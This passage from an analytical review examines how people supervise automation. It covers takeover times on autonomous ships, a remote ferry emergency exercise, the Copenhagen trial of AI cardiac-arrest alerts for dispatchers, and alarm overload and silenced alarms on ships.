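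The two papers share several authors and study closely matching factors, so they may describe the same participants and should not count as independent confirmation. The combined effect of boredom and time is plausible, because a bored supervisor may need a few extra seconds to get oriented, which matters much more in a 20-second window than in a 60-second one. But the evidence is weak if it comes from these 32 people, because an even split would have given only eight of them both the long wait and the short window.

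Thirty minutes is also short compared with a watch of several hours. Bainbridge thought people could keep their attention on an uneventful display for about half an hour, so the experiment ended around when she would expect the worst problems to begin.

### What captains think they need

Merchant captains already take over at short notice when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues argue in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* that this makes an ordinary ship a useful stand-in for an autonomous one, because from the captain's point of view it runs by itself until someone calls. They surveyed 47 master mariners online, 38 of whom had answered emergency calls, an average of about 11 each.

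The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Some estimated as much as 10 minutes for an emergency. More experienced captains did not give shorter estimates.

These figures are expert judgement. Nobody timed the captains, who had to remember events that may have happened years earlier. People tend to remember the moment they took charge more clearly than the confusion before it, and captains may not like to admit they were slow.

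For their most stressful emergency, the captains recalled needing 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 minutes available. Some captains may still have had less time than they needed. Three minutes would also be too long for some emergencies, such as the fast-growing fires on vehicle decks described earlier.

A remote operator sitting at a console might need less time than a captain who has to walk to the bridge. The survey does not show how much less, because it combined the walk with the time needed to understand the situation. But the operator may not have an officer to explain what has happened, as captains do. In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective, and 11 found them ineffective.

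The captains' answers also show how easily a designer could overlook an emergency. None of them mentioned fire when the researchers asked why officers usually called them to the bridge, but some did when asked about their most stressful call.

### Where the errors concentrate

In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. An unsafe action here can be a wrong command, a correct command at the wrong time or a failure to give any command.

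This concentration makes sense. An operator who misreads a display during steady supervision can correct the mistake a minute later. During a handover, the operator has to work out what is happening while the time to act runs out, and it may be unclear whether the person or the machine is in control.

But the review is better evidence of where mistakes are possible than of how often people make them. Cheng and colleagues note that analysts have relied mainly on expert judgement because few autonomous ships are in service. The number of possible errors analysts list also depends on how finely they divide the work. One analysis cited in the review lists 22 human errors, and another lists 190.

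### What a remote operator cannot do

A remote operator of a passenger ferry can make every decision correctly and still be unable to carry them out. In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) staged a series of emergencies on MF *Estelle*, a small automated ferry that carries up to 24 passengers on a 700-metre crossing in Stockholm. The ferry normally has one operator on board. The researchers treated it as uncrewed and had the operator work from its bridge with the windows covered, using only cameras, sensor displays and thruster controls. Three researchers played the passengers, and members of the Stockholm Fire Department took part in their real roles.

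First, a dummy went overboard. The operator could raise the alarm and hold the ferry nearby, but a passenger had to throw the lifebuoy and keep the casualty in sight. The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if the crews were busy, so the passengers might be the only people able to help for most of the critical period.

The exercise then simulated a battery fire and an evacuation. The operator could guide passengers to the rescue boat by voice, but could not help anyone climb into it or stop people crowding to one side. It could also be difficult to confirm that nobody was missing on a ferry with no passenger list. The exercise did not test any of this with a real crowd. Three briefed researchers are much easier to direct than 24 frightened strangers, some of whom may not understand the announcement. Passengers might also follow a voice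 from shore as readily as people followed the robot in the smoke experiment, which would be dangerous if the operator's cameras missed a fire near the exit.

Finally, the operator lost control of the ferry and it drifted towards an object. In the exercise, the operator anchored it remotely and firefighters came aboard to steer it. One firefighter said not everybody would feel comfortable "fidgeting with a computer screen, even with instructions". The participants wanted clearly marked physical controls on board that would work without a link to shore, such as a lever to release the anchor.

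Several conditions favoured the remote operator. The researchers assumed that the operator could start the fire suppression system remotely, which is not possible on the real ferry, and had an accurate count of the passengers. The operator was also physically on board and could feel the ferry move. Even so, the operator found "too many external links" to manage at the busiest moments, when the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers all needed attention.

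The operator did see one advantage in working away from the passengers, which felt much calmer than a safety drill on board. The calm could make it easier to think clearly, but it could also make the emergency feel like a video game. A calm operator may well make better decisions, but someone on the ferry still has to carry them out. In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, Gunhild Sætren, who manages the Arctic Safety Centre in Svalbard, lists authority, awareness, time and "the genuine ability to intervene" among the requirements for human control. By that standard, a remote operator has little control over an evacuation.

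### How many ships one person can supervise

Plans for remote operation often assume that one person will look after several ships. *Designing HMI for remote operation of urban autonomous ferries with CRIOP* describes city ferries as allowing this arrangement, and reports that *Estelle* has been operated remotely from 600 kilometres away. Man and Persson expect that the same arrangement may also be necessary for electric car ferries.

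There is little evidence on how many ships are too many to supervise. Veitch and colleagues found that performance was worse with three vessels than with one, but they tested no other numbers. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis at Leiden University, compared people monitoring one, three or six vessels. It had only 13 participants, so each group had four or five people.

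A rough calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose an operator is dealing with one of N ships for T hours, and each of the others needs help r times an hour on average, at random moments. The probability that at least one of them needs help before the operator has finished is

1 − e^(−(N − 1)rT)

The table assumes that each ship needs help once every ten hours on average, which is an illustrative figure.

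| Ships per operator | First problem takes 15 minutes | First problem takes 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 7% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 6 | 12% | 31% |
| 10 | 20% | 49% |

The real risk could be higher, because problems do not always occur independently. Fog, interference with satellite positioning or a failed communications link can affect every ship in an area at once.

There is therefore no single safe number of ships per operator. One person might supervise several cargo ships in open water if the ships rarely need help and can wait ten minutes for it. A ferry full of passengers in a busy harbour may need help within 20 seconds and then take up all of an operator's attention for 45 minutes. A centre that gives one person several such ferries needs a colleague who can take over the others as soon as one has an emergency. This adds handovers in which the colleague has to understand several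 ships at short notice, and errors concentrate in handovers of this kind.

### Why real takeovers may be slower

People in a simulator expect something to happen. The compass in the bridge experiment began to drift nine minutes into the exercise, but an officer at sea might go years without seeing such a fault. The officers in the Norwegian fjord experiment knew that the system had called them to look at a possible conflict, and everyone on *Estelle* had a briefing on the scenarios. Response times measured in simulators therefore leave out much of the time a supervisor on an ordinary night would need to accept that an alarm might be real.

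Some features of simulators could instead make people slower: the equipment is unfamiliar, no real ship is at risk, and participants may mistake an unexpected alarm for a software fault. But these are weaker reasons to distrust the results than the participants' expectation of trouble, particularly when the result is how long people take to notice a problem.

The way researchers record times can also make takeovers look faster than they were. In the compass experiment, the 16 participants who never reacted received a time of 660 seconds, because that was when the exercise ended. Their true times were longer, and some might not have noticed before the ship ran aground. Including them at 660 seconds makes the average too low, and leaving them out makes it lower still. Whichever average designers use, they still have to decide what the ship should do if nobody takes over.

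## Trials of automated alerts in emergency medical services

Researchers can show or hide alerts during real emergencies in a call centre, which they cannot do in a ship simulator. Copenhagen's ambulance service did this in 2018 and 2019 with software that analysed calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers the alerts made no clear difference to how many they recognised.

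A patient in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so someone else makes the call and the dispatcher has to work out by telephone what has happened. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions (CPR) until the ambulance arrives. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) write in *To explain or not to explain?*, a later analysis of the Copenhagen system, that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) report in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* that the city's dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of arrests, which were discovered only when the ambulance crew reached the patient.

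### How the Copenhagen alert worked

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 16-month test of the software. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, one neural network turned the speech into text and a second program classified the text. Every second, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability crossed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen, without a reason or confidence level.

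The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training in emergency calls. They could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. Amann and colleagues add that, under the protocol, dispatchers were supposed to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. The system was therefore a decision aid, and a person approved every dispatch.

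Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 calls in which software suspected a cardiac arrest, either showing the dispatcher an alert or hiding it. Dispatchers did not know when an alert had been hidden. The researchers then checked the national cardiac arrest registry to see which patients had really had an arrest. They excluded false alerts from the main comparison, along with some true ones, such as calls where CPR had started before the caller rang. Excluding calls after randomisation can bias a trial, but the risk seems small here because an alert cannot change whether the patient's heart had stopped.

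### More arrests recognised, perhaps by chance

The main comparison covered 654 arrests. The times are averages from the start of the call.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected the arrest after | 83 s | 80 s |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher recognised it after | 103 s | 102 s |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
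| CPR instructions started after | 151 s | 149 s |

Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 2.6 percentage points more arrests, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, so a useful benefit is possible. If the observed difference is real, the alerts cut missed arrests by more than a quarter, from 9.5 to 6.9 per cent. But if dispatchers had been using the alerts, they should also have recognised arrests sooner, and they did not.

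The trial was also too small to reliably detect a realistic benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a 10-percentage-point improvement, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier research. Dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. If the alerts had prevented a third of the misses, a trial of this size would probably not have detected the improvement.

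### The software alone and the dispatchers with its help

The software processed 169,049 calls during the trial, 1,110 of which concerned a cardiac arrest that no ambulance crew had witnessed. This table compares the software's and the dispatchers' performance on all those calls.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests detected | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly classified | 97.4% | 99.6% |
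| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Dispatchers who saw the software's alerts recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests it had detected, missing 22 of 318. Comparing this figure with the software's 85.0 per cent does not show that the dispatchers did better, because the software's own rate on those calls is 100 per cent by definition.

The dispatchers recognised 92 per cent of the 654 arrests in the main comparison but, as calculated from the counts, only about 57 per cent of the other 456. Blomberg and colleagues had excluded some of those 456 because the software missed them, and the rest for other reasons. It seems that software and dispatchers tend to recognise the same arrests, which limits how much an alert can add. Newer speech software might detect more of the arrests that this version missed, and dispatchers have much more room to improve on those arrests.

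Results from the software alone can be a misleading guide to its effect in use. In the earlier study of recorded calls, the software detected 84.1 per cent of arrests and dispatchers 72.5 per cent, according to *A Review of the Commercially Available ECG Detection and Transmission Systems*. *Artificial intelligence detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, a page on CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports that the software "reduced the amount of undetected cardiac arrests by 43 %" in a study of nearly 110,000 calls. The software's miss rate of 15.9 per cent is 42 per cent lower than the dispatchers' 27.5 per cent, so the claim appears to compare the two. Undetected arrests would have fallen by that much in practice only if dispatchers had acted on every alert.

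### Why the alerts changed so little

Amann and colleagues write that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted on the system's alert". If this refers to the correct alerts, it is hard to reconcile with dispatchers recognising 93 per cent of the cardiac arrests. Any explanation should instead address why dispatchers recognised hardly more arrests with the alerts than they would have without them, and no sooner.

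Much of the reason the alerts had little effect must be that dispatchers would have recognised about nine in ten of the arrests that the alerts identified anyway. But this cannot explain why dispatchers missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen, or why the alerts did not make them faster in the other cases.

The alerts may also have come too late to save much time. On average, the software detected an arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatcher did. A dispatcher who saw the alert still had to ask about consciousness and breathing and wait for the caller to check. If that took 20 seconds, the alert would have saved no time. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after the moment when a hidden one would have appeared. This result fits that explanation, but it would fit equally well if dispatchers had ignored the alerts.

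False alarms may have made dispatchers respond less to the alerts. Of the alerts shown, 82 per cent were false, and laboratory findings on compliance suggest that false alarms can have this effect. But dispatchers sent a full cardiac-arrest response to almost two-thirds of the calls with false alerts anyway, presumably because the patients were seriously ill for some other reason. These alerts might therefore not have seemed foolish to them. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether each dispatcher responded less after a run of false alerts, or by raising the alert threshold for a random half of calls.

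The dispatchers also had few chances to learn that the alert was useful. The whole centre saw about five alerts a day, only one of them true. If, for illustration, 50 dispatchers had shared the alerts equally, each would have seen about 52 in 16 months, including nine true ones. They would have recognised eight of those nine arrests without help, so each dispatcher would have had roughly one opportunity in the trial to see the software detect an arrest they would have missed.

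Amann and colleagues identify distrust as a possible cause, and suggest that the false alerts and the lack of explanations contributed to it. Their analysis draws on four online workshops between outside experts and two of the people behind the system, who also ran the trial. They report no interviews with dispatchers, so distrust remains a hypothesis. Blomberg and colleagues said they should have given dispatchers more education about the system. More education might reduce distrust, but it would help little when alerts come late or when dispatchers already recognise the arrest.

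The trial is even less informative about what dispatchers do when the software gives no alert. The software might have detected no cardiac arrest, the system might have hidden the alert at random, or the server might have been down, as it was for a quarter of all calls, so dispatchers had little reason to find the lack of an alert reassuring. Copenhagen put the system into use in autumn 2020, according to Zicari and colleagues. Once alerts are no longer hidden, the lack of one is better evidence that there is no arrest, and dispatchers may start to rely on it even though the software misses about one arrest in seven.

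### Would an explanation help?

Amann and colleagues argue that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert has no basis for an informed choice about whether to follow it. They doubt that such a system supports decisions. They consider it closest to what the German Data Ethics Committee calls an *algorithm-driven* decision, where a person formally decides but the machine's output leaves little room for choice. The committee's term for an automated final decision is *algorithm-determined*.

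A dispatcher can check an alert even if it comes with no reasons, just as a crew can send someone to look when a smoke detector goes off. For example, the dispatcher can ask the caller to watch the patient's chest. This takes time and depends on the caller, but it provides better evidence than any explanation of how the software works.

Amann and colleagues suggest highlighting the words that led to the alert. This could help if it drew attention to a remark that the dispatcher had dismissed earlier, such as a mention of odd breathing. But the highlighting would come from a second program that approximates the one that raised the alert, and it may not show what caused the alert. It would also give the dispatcher something else to read during the busiest part of the call. Amann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and want dispatchers to help design any explanation.

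They also point out that such systems are difficult to test. A trial can show a benefit only if dispatchers act on the alerts, but before the trial they have little evidence that doing so is wise. A trial can therefore fail because dispatchers distrust the system, and that failure gives them another reason to distrust it.

### When clinicians choose which alerts to confirm

Hospitals use automated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied one such alert, TREWS, by comparing patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly with other patients who had alerts. Better outcomes after quick confirmation would not by themselves prove that the alert helped, because clinicians may confirm alerts faster for some kinds of patients than for others. The Copenhagen trial avoided this problem by using random assignment.

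An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose 1,000 patients have straightforward sepsis, of whom 10 per cent die, and another 1,000 have several illnesses, of whom 20 per cent die. The alert has no effect on anyone. Clinicians quickly confirm 80 per cent of alerts for the straightforward patients but only 40 per cent for the complicated ones, whose symptoms are harder to interpret. The death rate is then 13.3 per cent among patients whose alerts were quickly confirmed and 17.5 per cent among the rest, so the alert appears to prevent about four deaths per hundred patients.

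The opposite bias is also possible, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Researchers can adjust for differences in the medical record, such as age and blood pressure, but not easily for how busy the ward was or whether a doctor suspected sepsis before the alert and would have treated it promptly anyway. Hiding a random share of alerts would avoid the problem, although a hospital may reasonably hesitate to hide a warning it trusts.

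Hospital alerts have also had trouble with accuracy and false alarms. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, a study of an intensive-care system, reports that algorithms have performed worse in clinical use than in development. Hospitals had to suppress alerts or change thresholds to make them tolerable. The Copenhagen software was as accurate on live calls as on recordings, so a loss of accuracy cannot explain why dispatchers gained so little from it.

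### Choosing the right moment to help

Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, looked at where in the dispatch process a machine might be useful. They observed a specialist team in Wales before anyone had built a tool for it. The team, usually one clinician and one allocator working 12-hour shifts, monitors nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and sends a critical care team to about 15 of them. Wilson and colleagues identified three main decision steps and concluded that the first was the most promising place for unobtrusive assistance.

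The cases that need a critical care team are about as rare as cardiac arrests were in Copenhagen. A tool as accurate as the Copenhagen software would flag about 64 of the 2,000 calls a day, about 13 of them correctly. As an alarm during a call, it would be wrong four times out of five. But it could greatly help two people scanning a long list, because it would narrow the 2,000 calls to 64 that deserve a closer look. They would still have to watch the rest of the list for the two cases a day that the tool missed.

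Wilson and colleagues also found that most of the team's interactions were between the two teammates, who often gave each other updates without being asked. A tool that interrupts them could supply information but also prevent some of these updates.

Some researchers are working on AI systems that would talk to callers directly. *DispatchMAS* (2025) generated 100 simulated emergency calls with an AI dispatcher, and four physicians judged whether its advice was helpful and whether it contacted the right services. This is a sensible early test of what the system says, but it involved no real callers, so it gives little idea of how the system would handle someone who panics or how a caller would react to a machine telling them to start chest compressions.

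### Who ambulance crews think should decide

Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about AI in their work. Nineteen worried about its accuracy, 11 about losing professional autonomy and 9 about liability. One paramedic said that if the AI recommended the wrong protocol, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it." Another feared that crews would become "bodies that move other bodies around".

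Hou and colleagues conclude that AI should act as a consultant rather than an authority, and that clinicians should be able to override it. This is their own design advice, and they do not report how many of the 25 clinicians agreed with it. The clinicians' suggestions are consistent with it. Even when asked to imagine a completely accurate AI, they proposed uses such as checking doses, suggesting diagnoses and writing reports, which leave treatment to the crew. But one interview question asked what an "AI assistant" should do, and people asked to design an assistant are unlikely to propose a system with authority over them.

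The advice on timing is less convincing. Hou and colleagues suggest that in the most serious emergencies, including cardiac arrest, AI should collect data silently and require nothing from the crew. Their reason is that clinicians rarely imagined using AI during assessment and treatment, when the mental load is highest, but ten of the eleven uses they list fall in those stages. The rule would also have silenced the Copenhagen alert if it had been applied to a call centre.

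None of the 25 was a dispatcher, and dispatchers might see things differently. Several crew members described arriving to find something very different from what dispatch had told them. One had been sent to cases of abdominal pain that turned out to be cardiac arrests. A clinician with that experience might welcome a machine that corrects the dispatcher but object to one that corrects the ambulance crew.

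### Sending help without approval

The Copenhagen trial compared a visible alert with a hidden one. It did not test automatic dispatch, but its data allow a rough estimate of its effects. If every alert had triggered a full response, the service would have sent help at the highest priority to 54 patients in the main comparison whose arrests dispatchers had not recognised. It would also have sent 1,519 additional full responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest, or about three a day and 28 for each arrest that dispatchers had missed.

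Blomberg and colleagues calculate that this would have increased the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7 per cent. The increase seems modest for a condition that kills within minutes, but physician-staffed vehicles would probably bear most of it, and a vehicle on a needless trip is unavailable for the next real emergency.

Amann and colleagues suggest that patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision. That could be true of the decision to send an ambulance, but someone still has to get the caller to start compressions, which keep blood flowing to the patient's brain until the ambulance arrives. In the group with visible alerts, dispatchers recognised 90 more arrests than they gave CPR instructions for, and failed to recognise only 22. Some of those callers could not reach the patient, and others were health workers who may not have needed instructions. Even so, improving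 what happens after recognition may save more lives than improving recognition.

Ambulance dispatch is well suited to a human override, because a dispatcher who finds that the patient is breathing normally can recall the ambulance. The machine could send the ambulance as soon as the alert appears, about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest, while the dispatcher keeps questioning the caller. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning alerts either to appear on the screen only or to send an ambulance as well. They would need to measure how soon chest compressions start as well as how soon the ambulance leaves, because a dispatcher who knows that help is coming may feel less urgency about getting the caller to begin compressions.

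## Records of alarms on ships and in rescue centres

Engineers on one large cruise ship heard an average of 105 alarms an hour, according to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025). By comparison, Copenhagen's whole ambulance centre saw about five alerts a day. Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets technical rules for ships and checks that they follow them, has interviewed crews about their alarms and then collected the alarm logs. Rescue coordination centres, which organise searches for people in distress, also deal with many false alarms, but their staff investigate each one.

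### Sixty-five officers on fifteen ships

In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug (2024) gathered answers for the first study from 65 officers on 15 ships, 60 in interviews and five online. The team chose ships with good safety records, reasoning that any problem on these ships probably exists on worse ones too.

A later conference paper with the same title, *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025), gives many of the results. Officers said that only 29 per cent of their ten most typical alarms required action. In a 1990s survey of control-room operators at chemical plants and power stations, the figure was 26 per cent. During a large fault or a demanding operation, 38 per cent of the engineers and 19 per cent of the bridge officers always had to accept alarms without time to read them. Only about 15 per cent of all officers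 never had to.

About 61 per cent of bridge officers said that at least four in ten alarms repeated one from the previous five minutes. Officers usually knew how to respond to alarms they had dealt with before, but Schliemann-Haug found that they had a limited understanding of the rest, most of which had no written procedure. Even so, none of them wanted to return to engine rooms that always had someone on watch.

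Crews might have exaggerated to a classification society that could change the rules, or told the interviewers what they seemed to want to hear. The interviewers knew of this risk, so they avoided wearing their surveyors' boiler suits. Officers underestimated the number of alarms, at least. Engineers on the ship that averaged 105 alarms an hour had estimated 22. On another occasion, bridge officers guessed that they had heard 50 to 70 alarms when observers had counted 163.

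### Have bridge alarms tripled?

The study's best-known result, reported in Marine Link's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established* (2024), is that the number of bridge alarms per hour in open sea had almost tripled in nearly two decades, a rise of 197 per cent.

The new figures come from two sister cruise ships, not all 15 ships. No single log covers every system on a bridge, so the researchers stood on the bridge and recorded each alarm by hand. They did this for about 33 hours, only part of which was in open sea. Motz and Baldauf, two researchers in Germany, had already linked new bridge systems and sensors to a growing number of alarms in field studies from 2007, so an increase is plausible. Its size is uncertain because the two modern cruise ships may differ from the earlier ships in many ways besides age.

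The recordings are more useful for describing a night's work. On a 16-hour voyage from Minorca to Mallorca in calm weather, 352 alarms sounded on the bridge and 728 in the engine control room. During a passage of less than three hours through the Strait of Gibraltar, 163 alarms sounded on the bridge, nearly all from the radar and the electronic chart. The officers mostly navigated by looking out of the windows.

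On a route similar to the Minorca voyage, the sister ship had about a third as many bridge alarms. Its captain had ordered more relaxed settings than company policy called for, but the harbours were also more open and the traffic slightly lighter. Both ships complied with IMO's performance standard for managing bridge alerts, so compliance alone does not keep the number of alarms down.

In a letter to the researchers, the captain of another large cruise ship described a chart alarm that sounded every 10 to 15 seconds during arrivals. It warned that the ship was about to leave its planned corridor, which had to be narrow all the way to the pier. Twelve displays sounded the alarm at slightly different times, and the helmsman could not always hear orders. The captain also counted an average of 61 fire-detection alarms, faults and early warnings a day. The earlier calculation that only one fire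 alarm in 2,300 is real assumed one false alarm a month. Faults and early warnings are not full fire alarms, but this crew evidently had far more to check than one alarm a month.

### What the benchmark of 30 an hour means

Chemical plants and power stations faced the same problem decades ago and now have standards for it. IEC 62682 is an international standard for alarm management, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Designers first justify each proposed alarm, a step called *rationalisation*, by deciding what the operator should do, how long there is to do it and what happens if the operator doesn't act. An alarm that requires no action fails this test. Once the plant is running, its managers check the alarm log against numerical targets.

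IEC 62682 recommends no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. The ten most frequent alarms should make up at most 5 per cent of the total, and fewer than five alarms should stay active for over 24 hours. No alarm should *chatter* (switch on and off repeatedly within a short time). About 80 per cent of alarms should have low priority and only about 5 per cent high priority, so that urgent alarms stand out.

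The benchmark in the ship study is fewer than 30 alarms an hour, or one every two minutes. Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the 11 ships met it. The limit is generous, since the suggested maximum rates in EEMUA 191 for low-, medium- and high-priority alarms add up to only about a dozen an hour. The standards are also meant for control rooms that are always staffed. A rate of 29 an hour would meet the benchmark, but an engineer who has to get out of bed for each alarm could not cope with it.

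Evidence that rationalisation works comes from two pairs of similar manufacturing units at an industrial site described by Schliemann-Haug and colleagues. The newer units had about 40 per cent more signals to monitor, but their designers had rationalised every alarm. In steady operation the newer units averaged about one alarm every ten minutes, while the older units had several times as many. The newer equipment may also have worked better, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to rationalisation.

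### Forty million events on eleven ships

Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm-related events from the machinery logs of 11 ships. The logs cover over 2,000 days. (The conference paper gives 2,000 hours, which must be a slip, because one ship's counts alone span a year.)

That is about 20,000 events per ship per day, several times the average number of alarms on even the busiest ship, so most of the 40 million events cannot be new alarms. Such logs usually also record when somebody acknowledges an alarm and when it clears.

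Press reports give two figures for alarms on cruise ships, 2,600 a day and 4,691 in ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is larger because it comes from the worst ten minutes on any ship, while 2,600 is a daily average. Daily averages on the cruise ships ranged from about 1,600 to 2,600, and one ship that averaged about 2,500 had 22,500 on its worst day. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) is therefore mistaken in describing 2,600 a day as a peak. Both figures count only alarms from the machinery automation system and exclude alarms on the bridge.

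The table gives results for each ship. For the five ships with engine rooms that can run unattended, the last column shows the share of nights with no machinery alarm between 10 pm and 6 am.

| Ship type | Most alarms in ten minutes | Share from the ten most frequent alarms | Nights without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise ship (no. 9) | 4,691 | 12% | – |
| Cruise ship (no. 2) | 2,976 | 64% | – |
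| Cruise ship (no. 16) | 2,401 | 30% | – |
| Car and passenger ferry | 408 | 27% | – |
| Vehicle carrier | 282 | 17% | 17% |
| Car and passenger ferry | 191 | 28% | – |
| Chemical tanker | 79 | 33% | 6% |
| Car and passenger ferry | 73 | 90% | 9% |
| Car and passenger ferry | 54 | 54% | – |
| Offshore supply ship | 52 | 36% | 70% |
| Product tanker | 21 | 36% | 62% |

Every ship exceeded the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, the product tanker by a factor of two and the worst cruise ship by a factor of 469. Cruise ships have machinery that cargo ships lack. On ship 2, the treatment plant for the spa pools and a chemical dosing system set off almost 149,000 alarms in 2023, which appeared in the same control room as propulsion alarms. The sample contains no container ships or bulk carriers, so it provides little evidence about much of the world's cargo fleet.

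Alarms on ship 9 peaked at nearly eight a second, faster than anyone can read. A bridge officer on another ship told the researchers, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe." Alarm floods also make automated final decisions harder to oversee. When a protection system shuts machinery down, even correctly, it sets off many alarms at once. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues point out that the crew then have great difficulty seeing whether anything has failed to shut down.

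### Nights with an alarm

Lloyd's Register reports that at least one alarm interrupted about 63 per cent of rest periods (10 pm to 6 am) on ships with unattended engine rooms. The simple average of the five figures in the table is 67 per cent, so the 63 per cent figure probably gives more weight to ships with longer logs.

The ships varied widely around this average. Alarms sounded on at least 83 per cent of nights on three of them, but on only 30 and 38 per cent on the other two. The logs don't record who woke up, and an alarm in an unattended engine room normally goes to the duty engineer first, so the other engineers may sleep through it. A night with one alarm also counts the same as a night with fifty in these percentages.

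Before a ship's engine room can be left unattended, the builders must show that it can run that way during sea trials lasting four to six hours. In service, between 38 and 84 per cent of periods of that length contained an alarm, so passing the trials is a poor guide to how well the engineers will sleep.

### Silenced alarms and bypassed circuits

Crews cope with the noise by silencing alarms without acknowledging them. The Maritime Executive reports that engineers described this as common practice. Silencing stops a chattering alarm, but the panel may also stay quiet if the fault becomes serious. Suppose the temperature in a tank rises above its limit, drops back and later rises again. The second rise sets off a new alarm if the engineer acknowledged the first, but may not if the engineer only silenced it.

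During one cruise ship's departure, the researchers observed 42 of the 106 alarms. The watchkeeper silenced 34 of these as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The researchers may have missed some of the other 64 because several sounded together. Others did not sound again because the watchkeeper had already silenced them.

Silencing an alarm is, at least on paper, a failure of compliance, but it also undermines reliance. An engineer who takes over the watch may not know that a colleague has silenced the alarm, and may assume that a quiet panel means the temperature is normal.

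Marine Link reports that some crews go further and physically bypass alarm circuits, but it gives no number of ships or circuits. The 2024 study found up to 70 manually suppressed alarms on a single ship, and the crews of all the ships visited had muffled their buzzers in some way. Unlike a muffled buzzer, which still makes some noise, a bypassed alarm gives no warning until somebody reconnects it.

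Some of this may be good judgement rather than alarm fatigue, because it is sensible to silence the spa pool alarm for the tenth time in an hour. The Maritime Executive reports that crews considered less than 10 per cent of alarms worth acting on. That is lower than the 29 per cent from the questionnaire, probably because officers there judged ten kinds of alarm rather than individual alarms, and useless alarms repeat more often than useful ones.

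The logs cannot show whether an engineer ignored an alarm out of weariness or because the alarm did not matter. To find out, researchers could compare how quickly the same crew responds to the same serious alarm after quiet and noisy watches. Laboratory experiments that Schliemann-Haug cites give some support for a real effect, since people waited longer to start looking for a fault, and put less effort into the search, as alarms became more likely to be false.

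### Repairing the ten worst alarms

Crews cannot remove alarms just because they are annoying. *Alarm Management*, published by ABS, another classification society, describes alarms as mandatory and indispensable. But crews can repair whatever keeps setting the alarms off. One of the researchers spent seven days on cruise ship 2, working with its engineers on the ten alarms that had sounded most often over six months.

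Some repairs were as easy as topping up a tank, while others took days of investigation. Two tanks in the steam system, called hot wells, kept setting off temperature alarms because someone had mounted two valves incorrectly. The automatic controller therefore worked in reverse, and each correction pushed the temperature further from its target. Raising the alarm limit would have reduced the alarms without fixing the valves.

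In signal detection theory, moving an alarm's limit to reduce false alarms causes more misses. Repairing a valve or replacing a faulty sensor reduces needless alarms without adding misses, because it keeps ordinary readings away from the limit. Many of the alarms were accurate. Among those with an obvious physical cause, the second most frequent was for a low level in what appears, from the log's abbreviations, to be the emergency generator's fuel tank. It sounded 28,134 times in six months. If the fuel level is close to the limit, sloshing can switch the alarm on and off repeatedly, but the tank does need filling.

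Marine Link describes the result as a cut of almost 50 per cent in total alarms over six months. The conference paper shows how the researchers arrived at this figure. The team dealt with six of the ten alarms during the week on board. These six had gone off 101,925 times, or about 21 per cent of the six-month total. The shipowner later dealt with the other four, which had gone off 121,600 times, or about 27 per cent of the total.

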